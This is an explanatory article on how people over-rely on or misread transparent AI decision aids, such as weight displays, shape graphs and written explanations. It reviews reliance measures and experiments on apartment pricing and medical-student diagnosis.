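# Over-reliance on and misreading of model graphs in transparent AI decision aids

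## What a transparent decision aid shows and how a worse choice is measured

A decision aid gives a person an estimate or a recommendation and leaves the final choice to them. Doctors use such aids to choose treatments, judges to decide whether to release defendants before trial, and house buyers to decide what to offer. The aid usually contains a statistical model fitted to past cases. A black-box display shows only the model's estimate, while a transparent display also shows something about how the model reaches it, such as how much each input counts.

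Experiments have found cases in which people choose worse with a transparent display than with the same model as a black box, even though seeing why an estimate came out high should help them spot a bad one. This could happen for several reasons. The user may overlook an unusual case because the display shows so much detail, trust the model more because it comes with an explanation, or misread a graph. The estimate itself may also be too optimistic, and the user may take it at face value. These problems need different remedies, and whether an experiment can tell them apart depends on what it compared and measured.

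### Four common displays

Suppose a woman wants to buy a five-year-old car that has been driven 40,000 miles. A website's model estimates that it will sell for £10,000. A display that shows only this estimate is a black-box display.

The site could add a table of weights, with a starting value of £16,000, minus £800 for each year of age and £50 for each thousand miles. She could then work out the £10,000 herself, and do the same for any other car on the site.

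In such a table, each year of age takes the same amount off the score, but real cars lose most of their value early. A generalized additive model (GAM) can allow for this because it adds up a separate curve for each input, each shown as a shape graph. The buyer finds five years on the horizontal axis of the age graph, and the height of the curve there is the amount that age adds to or subtracts from the model's score.

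A bar chart of input contributions covers one car only. If the average estimate is £9,000 and this car's estimate is £10,000, the bars divide the £1,000 difference among the inputs, with perhaps plus £1,500 for mileage and minus £500 for age. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) describes the wider family of "feature-based explanations" as scores or weights for how far each feature contributed to a prediction. SHAP values are a widely used version, calculated with one particular formula for dividing up the difference.

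A confidence figure might be an 80% chance that the car sells within £700 of the estimate. It describes how far off the estimate is likely to be and gives little information about how the model got there, but designers often put it on the same screen. It can affect how well people decide. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested four groups whose AI advice was right 66% of the time, but the AIs differed in how sharply their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Participants did better where the separation was sharper, and the group averages after advice ranged from 67% to 78% correct. The groups were small, with 21 to 23 people each.

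In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman presented the same model either as a points score or as an equivalent set of logical rules. Participants relied more on the points score and made more serious errors with it, so a finding about one transparent display may not apply to another.

### Trust, agreement and over-reliance

Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, use Lee and See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. Overtrust is then a belief that a model is more accurate or reliable than it is. Agreement, by contrast, is behaviour, and it occurs when the person's final choice matches the model's output.

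People's ratings of an aid are often a poor guide to how they use it, as in several experiments cited by Love and colleagues. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental papers, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. A trust questionnaire therefore cannot replace a record of people's choices.

Agreement, for its part, is harmless when the model is right. Researchers usually sort the possibilities into four cells:

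| | User follows the model | User departs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Model wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

*When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) uses this grid for an experiment in which people solved mazes with an AI's help. It measures over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that a participant adopted.

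The grid leaves out what the user would have chosen without the aid. If a user first picks a wrong answer, sees the same wrong answer from the model and keeps it, the grid counts this as over-reliance, even though the model didn't change the decision. Raees and Papangelis therefore lay out eight combinations of first decision, advice and final decision, and describe a newer scoring method that excludes cases where the person and model agreed from the start. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two simpler measures that are also common. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user switched to the system's answer. Neither measure accounts for who was right, so a user can score high on either with excellent judgement or with no judgement at all.

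Across the 10 datasets in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), people and AI initially disagreed in about a third of cases. When the AI was right in these disagreements (21% of all cases), people adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it was wrong (13% of all cases), they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. So roughly 14 in every 100 decisions went wrong because people rejected good advice, and about 3 because they took bad advice. In a setting like this, a display that simply made people agree with the AI more often would probably improve decisions.

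A further difficulty with the grid is that nobody knows, when choosing, whether the model is right. Someone who would be right 60% of the time alone and follows a model that is right 95% of the time has acted sensibly even when the model is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) separates "outcome-graded" reliance, which depends on whether the AI turned out to be correct, from "strategy-graded" reliance, which depends on whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person. Over-reliance covers both following a model's output when it is wrong and following it more closely than the available evidence warrants. Experimenters find outcomes much easier to count, and 13 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed count them.

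### Deviation and weight of advice

When the choice is a number, following comes in degrees, and two measures are standard. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, use both in their experiments on apartment prices. Write $m$ for the model's estimate, $u_1$ for the person's estimate before seeing it and $u_2$ for the person's final estimate. Then

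$$\text{deviation} = |m - u_2|, \qquad \text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}.$$

Deviation is the distance between the person's final estimate and the model's. Weight of advice is the fraction of the initial distance that the person moved toward the model's estimate.

Say the car buyer first guesses £8,000, sees the model's estimate of £10,000 and settles on £9,500. Her deviation is £500 and her weight of advice is 1,500/2,000, or 0.75. Her brother first guesses £9,500, sees the same estimate and keeps his guess. His deviation is also £500, but his weight of advice is 0. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added weight of advice because deviation alone cannot distinguish a person who moved toward the model's estimate from one who started near it.

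Weight of advice, when calculated with absolute values, does not show whether someone moved towards the advice or away from it. If the model estimates £10,000, a buyer who moves from £8,000 down to £7,000 scores 0.5, the same as one who moves halfway to the model's estimate. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) uses the signed version, $(u_2-u_1)/(m-u_1)$, which is negative when someone moves away from the advice and above 1 when they overshoot it. The ratio is also unstable when the first guess is close to the advice. For someone who starts at £9,950, a shift of £100 to £10,050 gives a weight of 2.

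The average weight people give to advice can also hide how they use it. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people and found that people moved 32%, 37% or 48% of the way to the advice when the adviser's description suggested low, neutral or high quality, respectively. But as Love and colleagues explain, a person who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30% has the same mean as someone who always moves 30% of the way. This matters for over-reliance because fully adopting advice in the wrong 30% of cases is far more dangerous than moving modestly towards it in all of them.

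Neither measure shows by itself that anyone relied too much. The buyer's 0.75 measures how far she moved. Whether she moved too far depends on how good the model is, how good her first guess was, and what she could have known about either.

### What a rational person would have done

Researchers need a standard for the right amount of reliance before they can call reliance excessive. They usually use a rational benchmark, which is the choice or average score of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the same information the participant has.

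For numerical estimates the idea has a simple form. Call a source precise if its errors are small (formally, precision is one divided by the variance of the errors). Let $r$ be the precision of the advice relative to the precision of the person's own prior belief. If both sources are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weight on the advice is

$$w = \frac{r}{1+r}.$$

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* uses this relation to infer how precise people take the advice to be from how far they move towards it. A weight of 0.75 corresponds to $r = 3$, so the car buyer behaves as if the model were three times as precise as she is. That weight is too high if she is a mechanic whose errors are typically as large as the model's, because $r$ is then 1 and she should have moved halfway. It is too low if she is a novice whose errors are typically three times as large as the model's,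 because $r$ is then 9 and she should have moved nine tenths of the way. An experimenter can't tell whether she gave the model too much or too little weight without having recorded her prior belief and how accurate it was.

The independence condition is restrictive because the person and the model often look at the same facts. Bennouna (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, builds a benchmark that allows for this overlap. In data from people who answered questions with an AI's help, assistance raised accuracy by 21 points even though people seriously under-relied on the AI, giving its information only about a quarter of the weight that a rational person would have given it.

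Participants must also have had enough information to choose well. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) gives the example of a person who takes an umbrella because of a forecast and then sees no rain. A fair score depends on whether taking the umbrella was the best response to the forecast, not on whether it rained. To choose that response, the person has to know what the experimenter rewards and have some idea of how forecasts relate to rain. Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about people's shortcomings, and found that only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition. The other 29 may still show that one group scored lower than another, but they are weak evidence that participants reasoned badly with the information they had.

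*On Interpretability and Overreliance* (Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun, 2024) used a stricter test. It compared a black-box model with an interpretable one, controlling for participants' prior beliefs and measuring reliance against rational behaviour, and found that interpretable models can cause over-reliance in this stronger sense.

A benchmark can also show why people fall short of the ideal score. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate the loss from following the model too often or too seldom overall from the loss from following it on the wrong occasions, even if the overall rate is fine. They applied this to an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues had used questions from the US law-school admission test and suspected over-reliance. Participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their scores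 very little. Nearly all the loss came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions, so making participants generally more sceptical would have barely improved their scores.

*Minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (Jessica Hullman, 2024) lists the ways a person can fall short of the ideal: starting with a wrong prior belief, failing to extract what the display contains, failing to update correctly on it, and choosing a poor action given the resulting belief. Overtrust is a wrong prior belief, while misreading a graph or missing an odd detail is a failure of extraction. An optimistic output fits the list less neatly, because a user can read the figure and reason from it correctly but still choose badly if nobody has said how often such figures come true.

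### Worse than what?

The claim that people choose worse with a display can rest on any of three comparisons, and they answer different questions.

Comparing a person's choices using the aid with their choices alone shows whether the aid is worth having, while comparing them with the model's own choices shows whether the person adds to the model's accuracy. The two comparisons often give different answers. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that, on cases where the AI's predictions were accurate, clinicians chose the right treatment 76% of the time alone and 81% with the AI, while the AI by itself was right 91% of the time. Clinicians therefore did better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone. This selection of cases favours the AI, because it left clinicians few of the AI's errors to correct.

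Neither comparison isolates the effect of transparency. To do that, an experiment has to show two groups the same model with the same estimates, but show one group more of the model's workings. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, likewise define the practical value of an explanation as the causal effect of providing it. They also prove that an explanation computed from the inputs and the prediction has no value to an ideal reasoner who already has both and knows how they relate to the outcome. Such a reasoner could ignore the explanation, so it would do no harm either. Any gain or loss in an experiment of this kind therefore comes from the way real people take in information. The average gain seems to be small. Guo et al. cite a meta-analysis of 370 effects from 106 experiments, in which explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

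An invented example shows how much the comparisons can differ. A car dealer must decide whether to buy each of 100 cars at auction, and a model recommends buying or passing on each one. The model is right about 80 cars and wrong about 20.

| | Right choices where the model is right (80 cars) | Right choices where the model is wrong (20 cars) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer alone | 58 | 12 | 70 |
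| Model alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Dealer with black-box display | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| Dealer with transparent display | 78 | 4 | 82 |

A vendor who compares a dealer using the transparent display with an unaided dealer can report 12 more right choices per 100. The dealer using the display also makes 2 more right choices per 100 than the model alone. Only a comparison with the black-box display shows that the added detail reduces the dealer's right choices by 4 per 100.

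Overall accuracy can also hide a drop in how many of the model's errors the dealer catches, especially when those errors are rare. With the transparent display, the dealer follows good recommendations slightly more often (78 against 76) but catches far fewer bad ones (4 against 10). If a better model were wrong about only 40 cars in 1,000 and the dealer's habits stayed the same, the dealer would make 932 right choices with the black-box display (912 where the model is right and 20 where it is wrong) and 944 with the transparent one (936 and 8). The transparent display would come out ahead by 12 cars, even though the dealer would catch only 8 of the 40 bad recommendations instead of 20. If missing a bad recommendation costs more than twice as much as turning down a good one, the dealer would lose money by switching to the transparent display, despite its higher accuracy.

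Experiments that report results separately for right and wrong advice show why this matters. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect of explanations on whether people followed the advice also did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. The overall gain is therefore not evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people the model's two candidate answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly. On questions it had answered incorrectly, the gain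 was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero, and participants still adopted its wrong suggestion 61% of the time.

Separate reporting is harder when the model is good, because participants then see few wrong answers. Each participant in the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues saw only four. People's behaviour can also change as they keep using an aid. Over many cases, a user may learn where the model fails or may stop checking, and a short experiment can miss either change. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes.

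## Missing the model's mistakes when its workings are visible

The best-known evidence that people miss more of a model's mistakes when they can see its workings comes from the apartment-price experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, first posted in 2018 and published in final form in 2021. They ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants and registered their hypotheses before each one. They expected people who saw the workings to be better at correcting the model. In three of the four experiments, people who saw the workings instead stayed closer to the model's bad estimate on flats with an odd layout, though the cause is less certain than the effect itself.

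### A flat that the model overprices

Participants estimated the selling prices of flats on the Upper West Side of Manhattan. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, including its floor area and how many bedrooms and bathrooms it had. In the first experiment, four groups also saw the estimates of a linear regression model, and a fifth group had no model. The model used only bathrooms and floor area for two of the four groups, and all eight facts for the other two. Within each pair, one group saw the model's weights and the other saw a black box.

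The researchers fitted the two versions and chose the flats so that both versions gave the same estimate, rounded to the nearest $100,000, for every flat but one. The display was therefore almost the only difference between the groups.

For each of ten practice flats, participants saw the model's estimate, gave their own price, and then learned the true price. They then priced twelve new flats without feedback. For each, they guessed the model's estimate, saw the actual estimate, and gave their own price. The first ten flats were ordinary, and the last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms.

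The very last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-input model adds $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracts a fixed $260,000, so its estimate in dollars was

$$3 \times 350{,}000 + 726 \times 1{,}000 - 260{,}000 = 1{,}516{,}000.$$

The model would price the same flat with one bathroom at $816,000. The two extra bathrooms add $700,000, even though they must take space from the living area because the flat gets no bigger. In ordinary flats, a second bathroom tends to come with a second or third bedroom, and the bathroom weight reflects what buyers pay in those flats. The model can't lower that weight for a one-bedroom flat, because each input adds its amount regardless of the others.

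Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the model's weights to design a layout that the model would overprice. Anyone who could see the weights could have worked out that the model's price would be too high.

This flat is invented, so it has no true price, and nobody can say exactly how wrong a participant's answer was. Two real flats, each with one bedroom and 750 square feet, give a rough idea. One was a practice flat with one bathroom, which sold for $849,000. The other was the second unusual test flat, which had two bathrooms and sold for $649,000. The two-input model's estimate for it was $1.19 million.

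### Ordinary flats and unusual ones

On the ten ordinary flats, the groups in the first experiment had these averages, in thousands of dollars:

| Group | Error in guessing the model's estimate | Deviation from the model's estimate | Error against the sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, weights visible | 132 | 155 | 233 |
| Eight inputs, weights visible | 261 | 164 | 248 |
| Two inputs, black box | 206 | 144 | 232 |
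| Eight inputs, black box | 239 | 151 | 234 |
| No model | – | – | 331 |

Having a model cut people's average error by roughly $80,000 to $100,000. Copying the model would have cut it further, because the model's own errors on these flats averaged about $180,000.

People who saw two weights were much better at guessing what the model would estimate, but they did not follow it more closely than people with the eight-input black box, which was the preregistered comparison. Across the two-input and eight-input versions, people who saw weights gave estimates about $12,000 further from the model's than people who didn't, a small but statistically significant difference. The group with eight visible weights did worst on all three measures, although its extra error against the sale price was only about 1% of the average price.

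On the invented three-bathroom flat, the pattern reversed. The two groups who saw the weights gave average prices of $1.48 million and $1.38 million, while the two black-box groups gave $1.36 million and $1.25 million. The model's bad estimate raised all four averages above that of the group with no model, and people who could see the weights averaged about $125,000 more than those who couldn't. In a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, the gap was about $14,000 when the model's estimate was about $150,000.

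The two-bathroom flat is real, so people's answers can be checked against its sale price. In both experiments, people with a model priced it less accurately than people without one, and people who saw the model's weights priced it less accurately than people who saw a black box. Yet the answers of these last two groups did not differ detectably in their distance from the model's estimate. If every answer had fallen between the sale price and the estimate, a larger error would have meant an equally smaller deviation from the estimate, so some people must have answered outside that range. Deviation ignores direction, but only an answer below the estimate corrects the model's mistake, so the researchers used the signed difference in their fourth experiment.

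### Guessing before seeing the model

The third experiment used weight of advice, which requires each person's own estimate first. A thousand new participants priced all twelve flats before hearing about the model. They then saw each flat again, with their earlier price next to the model's estimate, and gave a final price. This time, people who saw the model's weights were no worse at correcting it on either unusual flat than people who didn't.

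The final design collected all the first guesses before showing any of the model's estimates because of what happened in a pilot, where people guessed the price of one flat, saw the model's estimate for it, and moved on to the next. Those who saw the model's two weights began to make first guesses close to estimates they had not yet seen. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these participants had learned the weights and were using them to price the next flat.

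The researchers proposed two causes, working together, to explain why the harm had disappeared. One was information overload, by which they meant that a crowded screen draws attention away from the facts about the flat, and explicitly not that it fills up working memory. People who have already priced a flat on their own have had a chance to notice its three bathrooms before any weights appear.

The other proposed cause was anchoring. In the first two experiments, participants gave their final price while looking at their own guess of the model's estimate. Those who saw the model's two weights could calculate that estimate, so their guesses were often close to $1.5 million. Black-box participants guessed lower, apparently because they wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, and these guesses may have lowered their final prices. In the third experiment, everyone looked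 at their own earlier price instead.

The third experiment cannot show which of these causes mattered, because it simultaneously dropped the step of guessing the model's estimate, put the person's own price on the screen, and gave people no practice with the model. It also had no group that saw the model without guessing first. The evidence for guessing first as a remedy therefore comes from comparing experiments with different designs.

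### A warning about unusual flats

The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, went back to showing the model from the start, but participants no longer had to guess its estimate. Only the two-input model was used. The test flats included the invented three-bathroom flat and an even more unusual invented one, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the model priced at $1.14 million. For these two flats, half the participants saw a red warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and that they should take this into account in their predictions.

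Average prices, in millions of dollars, were as follows:

| Flat and message | Weights visible | Black box | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 726 sq ft, no warning | 1.43 | 1.32 | 0.11 |
| 726 sq ft, warning | 1.27 | 1.27 | 0.00 |
| 350 sq ft, no warning | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| 350 sq ft, warning | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.05 |

Without the warning, people who saw the weights again stayed about $110,000 closer to the bad estimates on each flat. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no significant difference between the displays on either flat when people were warned, and concluded that the harm had disappeared.

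That is fair for the larger flat but too strong for the smaller one, where nearly half the gap remained. Finding a gap that is significant without the warning but not with it does not show that the warning reduced the gap. That requires a test of the change itself, which the researchers do not report. Their published averages and test statistics imply a standard error of roughly $30,000 for each gap on the smaller flat. The gap there shrank by about $60,000, with a standard error of about $44,000, so the change could easily be chance. The gap on the larger flat shrank by about $110,000, which is unlikely to be chance if the uncertainty was similar.

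The warning also left most of the overpricing in place. People who saw it still valued the 726-square-foot flat at $1.27 million on average, far above the $849,000 and $649,000 that real one-bedroom flats of about that size sold for. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* suggests a reason. In an online experiment, people forecast demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help, and tended to give its forecasts the same weight whether or not they knew something useful that the algorithm didn't. This habit raised their errors by 20% to 61%. With an ordinary flat, people typically move 60% of the way from their own estimate to the model's. Someone who does the same here, starting at $900,000 when the model says $1.5 million, will answer $1.26 million. This habit would cause overpricing whether or not the model's weights were visible, so it can't explain why showing them makes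 the overpricing worse.

### Overload, anchoring or persuasion

Anchoring on a guess of the model's estimate cannot fully explain the gap, which remained in the fourth experiment, where nobody made such a guess. Such anchoring may have added to the harm in the first two experiments. Everyone also saw the model's actual estimate, which probably acted as an anchor too, but it was the same for both displays.

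There is little evidence that seeing inside the model persuaded people to trust it more. Greater trust should have led them to follow it more closely on ordinary flats as well, but in the first experiment they followed it slightly less. They reported slightly more confidence in the model with two visible weights than in the eight-input black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference did not appear in the second experiment.

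The third experiment looks more like persuasion. Weight of advice averaged 0.64 in both groups that saw weights, compared with 0.55 and 0.60 in the black-box groups, and the effect of visible weights was statistically significant. But this was the experiment in which visible weights did no harm on the unusual flats. A general increase in trust should have appeared on both kinds of flat in the same experiment, which didn't happen in any of the first three.

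A narrower kind of persuasion is harder to rule out. People who saw the two-input weights read in the instructions that each bathroom was worth $350,000. Someone who took this as a fact about the housing market could notice the odd layout with its three bathrooms, add up the price and mistakenly accept the model's $1.5 million as reasonable. The pilot suggests that people do pick up the weights and use them in this way. This kind of persuasion would also explain why the harm disappeared in the third experiment, where people had settled on their own price before they saw any weights.

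If overload is the cause, eight weights should do more harm than two. The first two experiments found no clear sign of this on the three-bathroom flat. But people with two weights were better at working out the model's estimate, so they may have had a higher anchor, which could have hidden any extra harm from eight weights. The fourth experiment removed that anchor but used only two weights, so none of the four shows the effect of more detail by itself.

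The warning's success doesn't settle the matter either. It drew attention to the odd layout, as a remedy for overload should, but it also told people to use that layout in their answer, which hints that the model's estimate needs adjusting. That hint would have been a reason to lower their price even for someone who had noticed the bathrooms and trusted the $350,000 weight. The warning also lowered the black-box groups' prices, by about $50,000 and $80,000, so it affected people who had no weights to distract them.

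In its last demand-forecasting experiment, *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* tested an intervention that steered people away from averaging their own forecast with the algorithm's and towards adjusting the algorithm's forecast only for what they alone knew. Errors fell by 34%. This suggests that advice about when to depart from a model can improve decisions even where too much detail is not the problem.

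To separate these explanations, an experimenter could ask participants afterwards how many bathrooms the flat had, or track where they looked. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues took no such measurements and list this as a limitation. An experimenter could also replace the weights with an equally busy panel of irrelevant numbers. This panel should do about as much harm as the weights if overload is the cause, but none if people are adopting the model's prices.

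Overload is a plausible explanation on current evidence, and it fits the results better than a general increase in trust does. How far these findings apply elsewhere is also uncertain. All the unusual flats had too many bathrooms, so the experiments tested only one kind of mistake, which was always an overestimate. The participants were members of the public, and the model they used was a simple linear one.

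The researchers knew in advance which flats were unusual, so their warning had an advantage that a real one would lack. They suggest training a second model to find such cases. That model would sometimes flag ordinary flats, and a false alarm could lead people to reject estimates they would do better to copy.

### Later work on attention and mental load

Added detail can overload people only if they look at it, and often they may not. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that its researchers had assumed participants would read every explanation in detail, but found from the data that this was wrong. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that users who think an AI is generally reliable may see little point in reading its explanations. Skipping the explanation would lead people to accept the model's answers passively, but it can't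 account for the apartment results. People who ignore the weights are in much the same position as people with a black box, yet the group shown the weights behaved differently from the black-box group.

Some users complain of too much detail. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), a study of how to design explanations, quotes one participant who spoke of "complete information overload" and describes long blocks of text overwhelming people under time pressure. The study recorded how people felt but did not test whether they made worse decisions as a result.

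Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, offer a mathematical theory of when explanations become harmful. They suppose that reading explanations uses up working memory and wears down a person's sense of being in control. If $I$ is the amount of detail on a scale from 0 to 5, that sense of control grows or shrinks on average at the rate

$$\mu(I) = 0.10 - 0.05I - 0.01I^2$$

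per ten minutes. The rate turns negative at about $I = 1.5$. Once the sense of control falls below a certain level, the person stops using the aid, which at a detail level of 4 takes about 25 minutes on average. People with more working memory last longer.

No human data support this theory yet. Margondai and Mouloua chose the numbers partly to reproduce a pattern from earlier studies, in which some explanation helped and a lot of it hurt. Their simulations confirm that their derived results follow from the equations, but don't show that people behave this way.

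Even if the theory is right, it describes a different failure from the one in the apartment experiments. It predicts that overloaded people give up on the aid, but participants who saw the model's weights stayed closer to its worst estimates. The theory also concerns working memory, while the explanation suggested for the apartment results concerns visual attention.

The theory raises the question of whether the harm builds up over a session, which the apartment experiments leave open. In all four experiments, the unusual apartments came at or near the end. In the first, the researchers put them last so that an obvious mistake would not make people distrust the model on the ordinary apartments. Participants always saw the unusual apartments after a series of ordinary ones, so fatigue or growing familiarity with the model may have contributed to what they missed.

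## Believing a model more because it is explained

The apartment experiments gave little sign that seeing a model's weights made people trust it more in general. In other experiments, most of them with written explanations, people believed an AI's answer more when it came with an explanation, even if the answer was wrong. Unlike overload, this can happen to someone who takes in everything on the screen. But *Explanations can reduce overreliance on ai systems during decision-making* describes conditions in which explanations made people less likely to follow wrong answers.

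### Justified and unjustified persuasion

An explanation should persuade people if convincing explanations come more often with right answers than with wrong ones. Suppose the car buyer knows that four in five of the website's estimates are good, so the odds that an estimate is good are 4 to 1. After she reads an explanation $e$, the odds should be

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{good}\mid e)}{\Pr(\text{bad}\mid e)}=\frac{\Pr(\text{good})}{\Pr(\text{bad})}\times\frac{\Pr(e\mid\text{good})}{\Pr(e\mid\text{bad})}.$$

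Suppose a buyer is 80% sure that a model's estimate is good, which is odds of 4 to 1, and then reads a convincing explanation of it. If explanations this convincing accompany 90% of good estimates and 30% of bad ones, the explanation triples the odds to 12 to 1, and she should be 92% sure. If they accompany 90% of both, the explanation is no evidence that the estimate is good, and she should stay at 80%. If she becomes 92% sure anyway, the explanation has made her overtrust the model.

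How much an explanation reveals also depends on what the reader already knows. A bar chart might show that the model added £1,500 to a car's estimated price for low mileage. If the buyer has seen from the odometer that the seller mistyped the mileage, the chart gives her a good reason to reject the estimate. Otherwise she learns only how the model reached its figure, which isn't enough to judge whether the figure is right.

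An explanation can mislead even when its content is correct. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays, some of which came with an AI's diagnosis and an explanation. When the diagnosis was wrong, explanations that described the image correctly misled participants into agreeing with the AI.

### The experiment with 257 medical students

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, using students in their fourth to sixth years at a Chinese medical school. Each student worked through 15 cases with five possible answers. For each case, they split 100% probability among the answers, saw advice from ChatGPT-4o, and then split it again. They earned more money the more probability they put on the correct answer. The AI was right about 73% of the time, while the students had scored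 about 62% on their own in an earlier test. Randomly chosen students also saw the AI's written explanation of its advice.

The students' average final probability on the correct answer was as follows:

| | No explanation | Explanation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |

When the AI was right, explanations halved the probability students assigned to the other answers, from 12.6% to 6.3%. When it was wrong, explanations cut the probability they assigned to the correct answer by about a third. Explanations therefore made the advice more convincing in both cases, though perhaps slightly more so when it was right. Most of the harm came from the wrong advice itself, because students who saw it without an explanation assigned only 14.3% to the correct answer.

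Khanna and colleagues describe the effect of an explanation as an extra weight on the AI's answer. Let $p$ be the probability that a student first gives to the answer the AI goes on to recommend, and let $\mu$ be the AI's accuracy. If the AI's errors fall evenly on the four wrong answers, their model makes the student's final odds on the recommended answer

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{4\mu}{1-\mu}\times e^{\lambda q}.$$

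A rational person would use only the first two factors. The third is the persuasion weight, where $q$ is how good the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ is how easily explanations sway the student.

For an AI with 73% accuracy, the middle factor is 10.8. A student who gives the recommended answer a 20% chance starts with odds of 0.25, and multiplying by this factor raises them to 2.7, or 73%. If a persuasive explanation then doubles the odds, the student ends at 84%. The model assumes that explanations seem equally good on average whether the AI is right or wrong, because the AI has no information about whether its answer is correct when it writes its reasons. Under that assumption, any persuasion weight above 1 is unjustified.

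To measure how far students overreacted, Khanna and colleagues ran the rational part of the model backwards. From each student's first and final probabilities, they calculated how accurate the AI would have to be for a rational person to make the same change. The student who goes from 20% to 84% behaves as if the AI were right 84% of the time. Khanna and colleagues illustrate the method with a change from 30% to 85%, which they say implies an accuracy of about 85%. Their formula gives 77%, only slightly above the AI's true accuracy.

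When the AI was right, students who saw explanations behaved on average as if its accuracy were 88.2%, and those who didn't behaved as if it were 83.9%. Khanna and colleagues stress that the first figure is 15.2 points too high, but explanations account for only 4.3 of those points. When the AI was wrong, the implied accuracy was 79.2% with explanations and 75.8% without them.

The gap between right and wrong advice was therefore 8.1 points without explanations and 9.0 with them. On this measure, explanations made students trust the AI more but hardly changed how well they told good advice from bad. Khanna and colleagues reach a harsher conclusion from the total change in a student's five probabilities, which explanations increased more for wrong advice than for right advice. Their benchmark may also be too strict, since it treats the AI as 73% accurate on every case, and a student who recognises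 sound medicine in an explanation has good reason to go above the benchmark.

### Net effect and break-even accuracy

If explanations add $g$ points when the AI is right and subtract $h$ points when it is wrong, their net effect is $\mu g-(1-\mu)h$, where $\mu$ is the AI's accuracy. This is zero when $\mu=h/(g+h)$. *AI Transparency Paradox*, an undated draft of the medical-student study, gives different figures for $g$ and $h$ from the same 3,855 decisions, so both estimates depend on how the researchers analysed the data.

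| Version | Gain when AI right | Loss when AI wrong | Net at 73% accuracy | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 6.3 | 4.9 | +3.3 | 44% |
| Undated draft | 4.3 | 4.6 | +1.9 | 52% |

The draft gives the net gain as 3.2 points, but that is roughly the gain from right advice before subtracting the loss from wrong advice.

In either version, explanations helped these students on average. The break-even figures assume that the gain and the loss would stay the same if the AI's accuracy changed, which is doubtful because people might follow a much worse AI less closely and find its explanations less convincing. The calculation also gives lost and gained points equal weight. On the 2025 figures, the benefit at 73% accuracy would disappear if a point lost on wrong advice mattered about 3.5 times as much as a point gained on right advice.

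The averages also hide a large difference between students whose first answer was correct and those whose first answer was wrong. The final probabilities on the correct answer were:

| First answer | AI right, without and with explanation | AI wrong, without and with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.2% and 96.8% | 35.7% and 21.3% |
| Wrong | 74.6% and 88.4% | 4.9% and 3.6% |

Students who already had the correct answer gained almost nothing from explanations and lost 14 points when the AI was wrong. By the same formula, the AI would have to be right about 96% of the time for explanations to benefit them. For students who started with a wrong answer, explanations would help on balance even if the AI were right only 9% of the time. A designer can't easily act on this, because nobody knows in advance which students will start with the correct answer.

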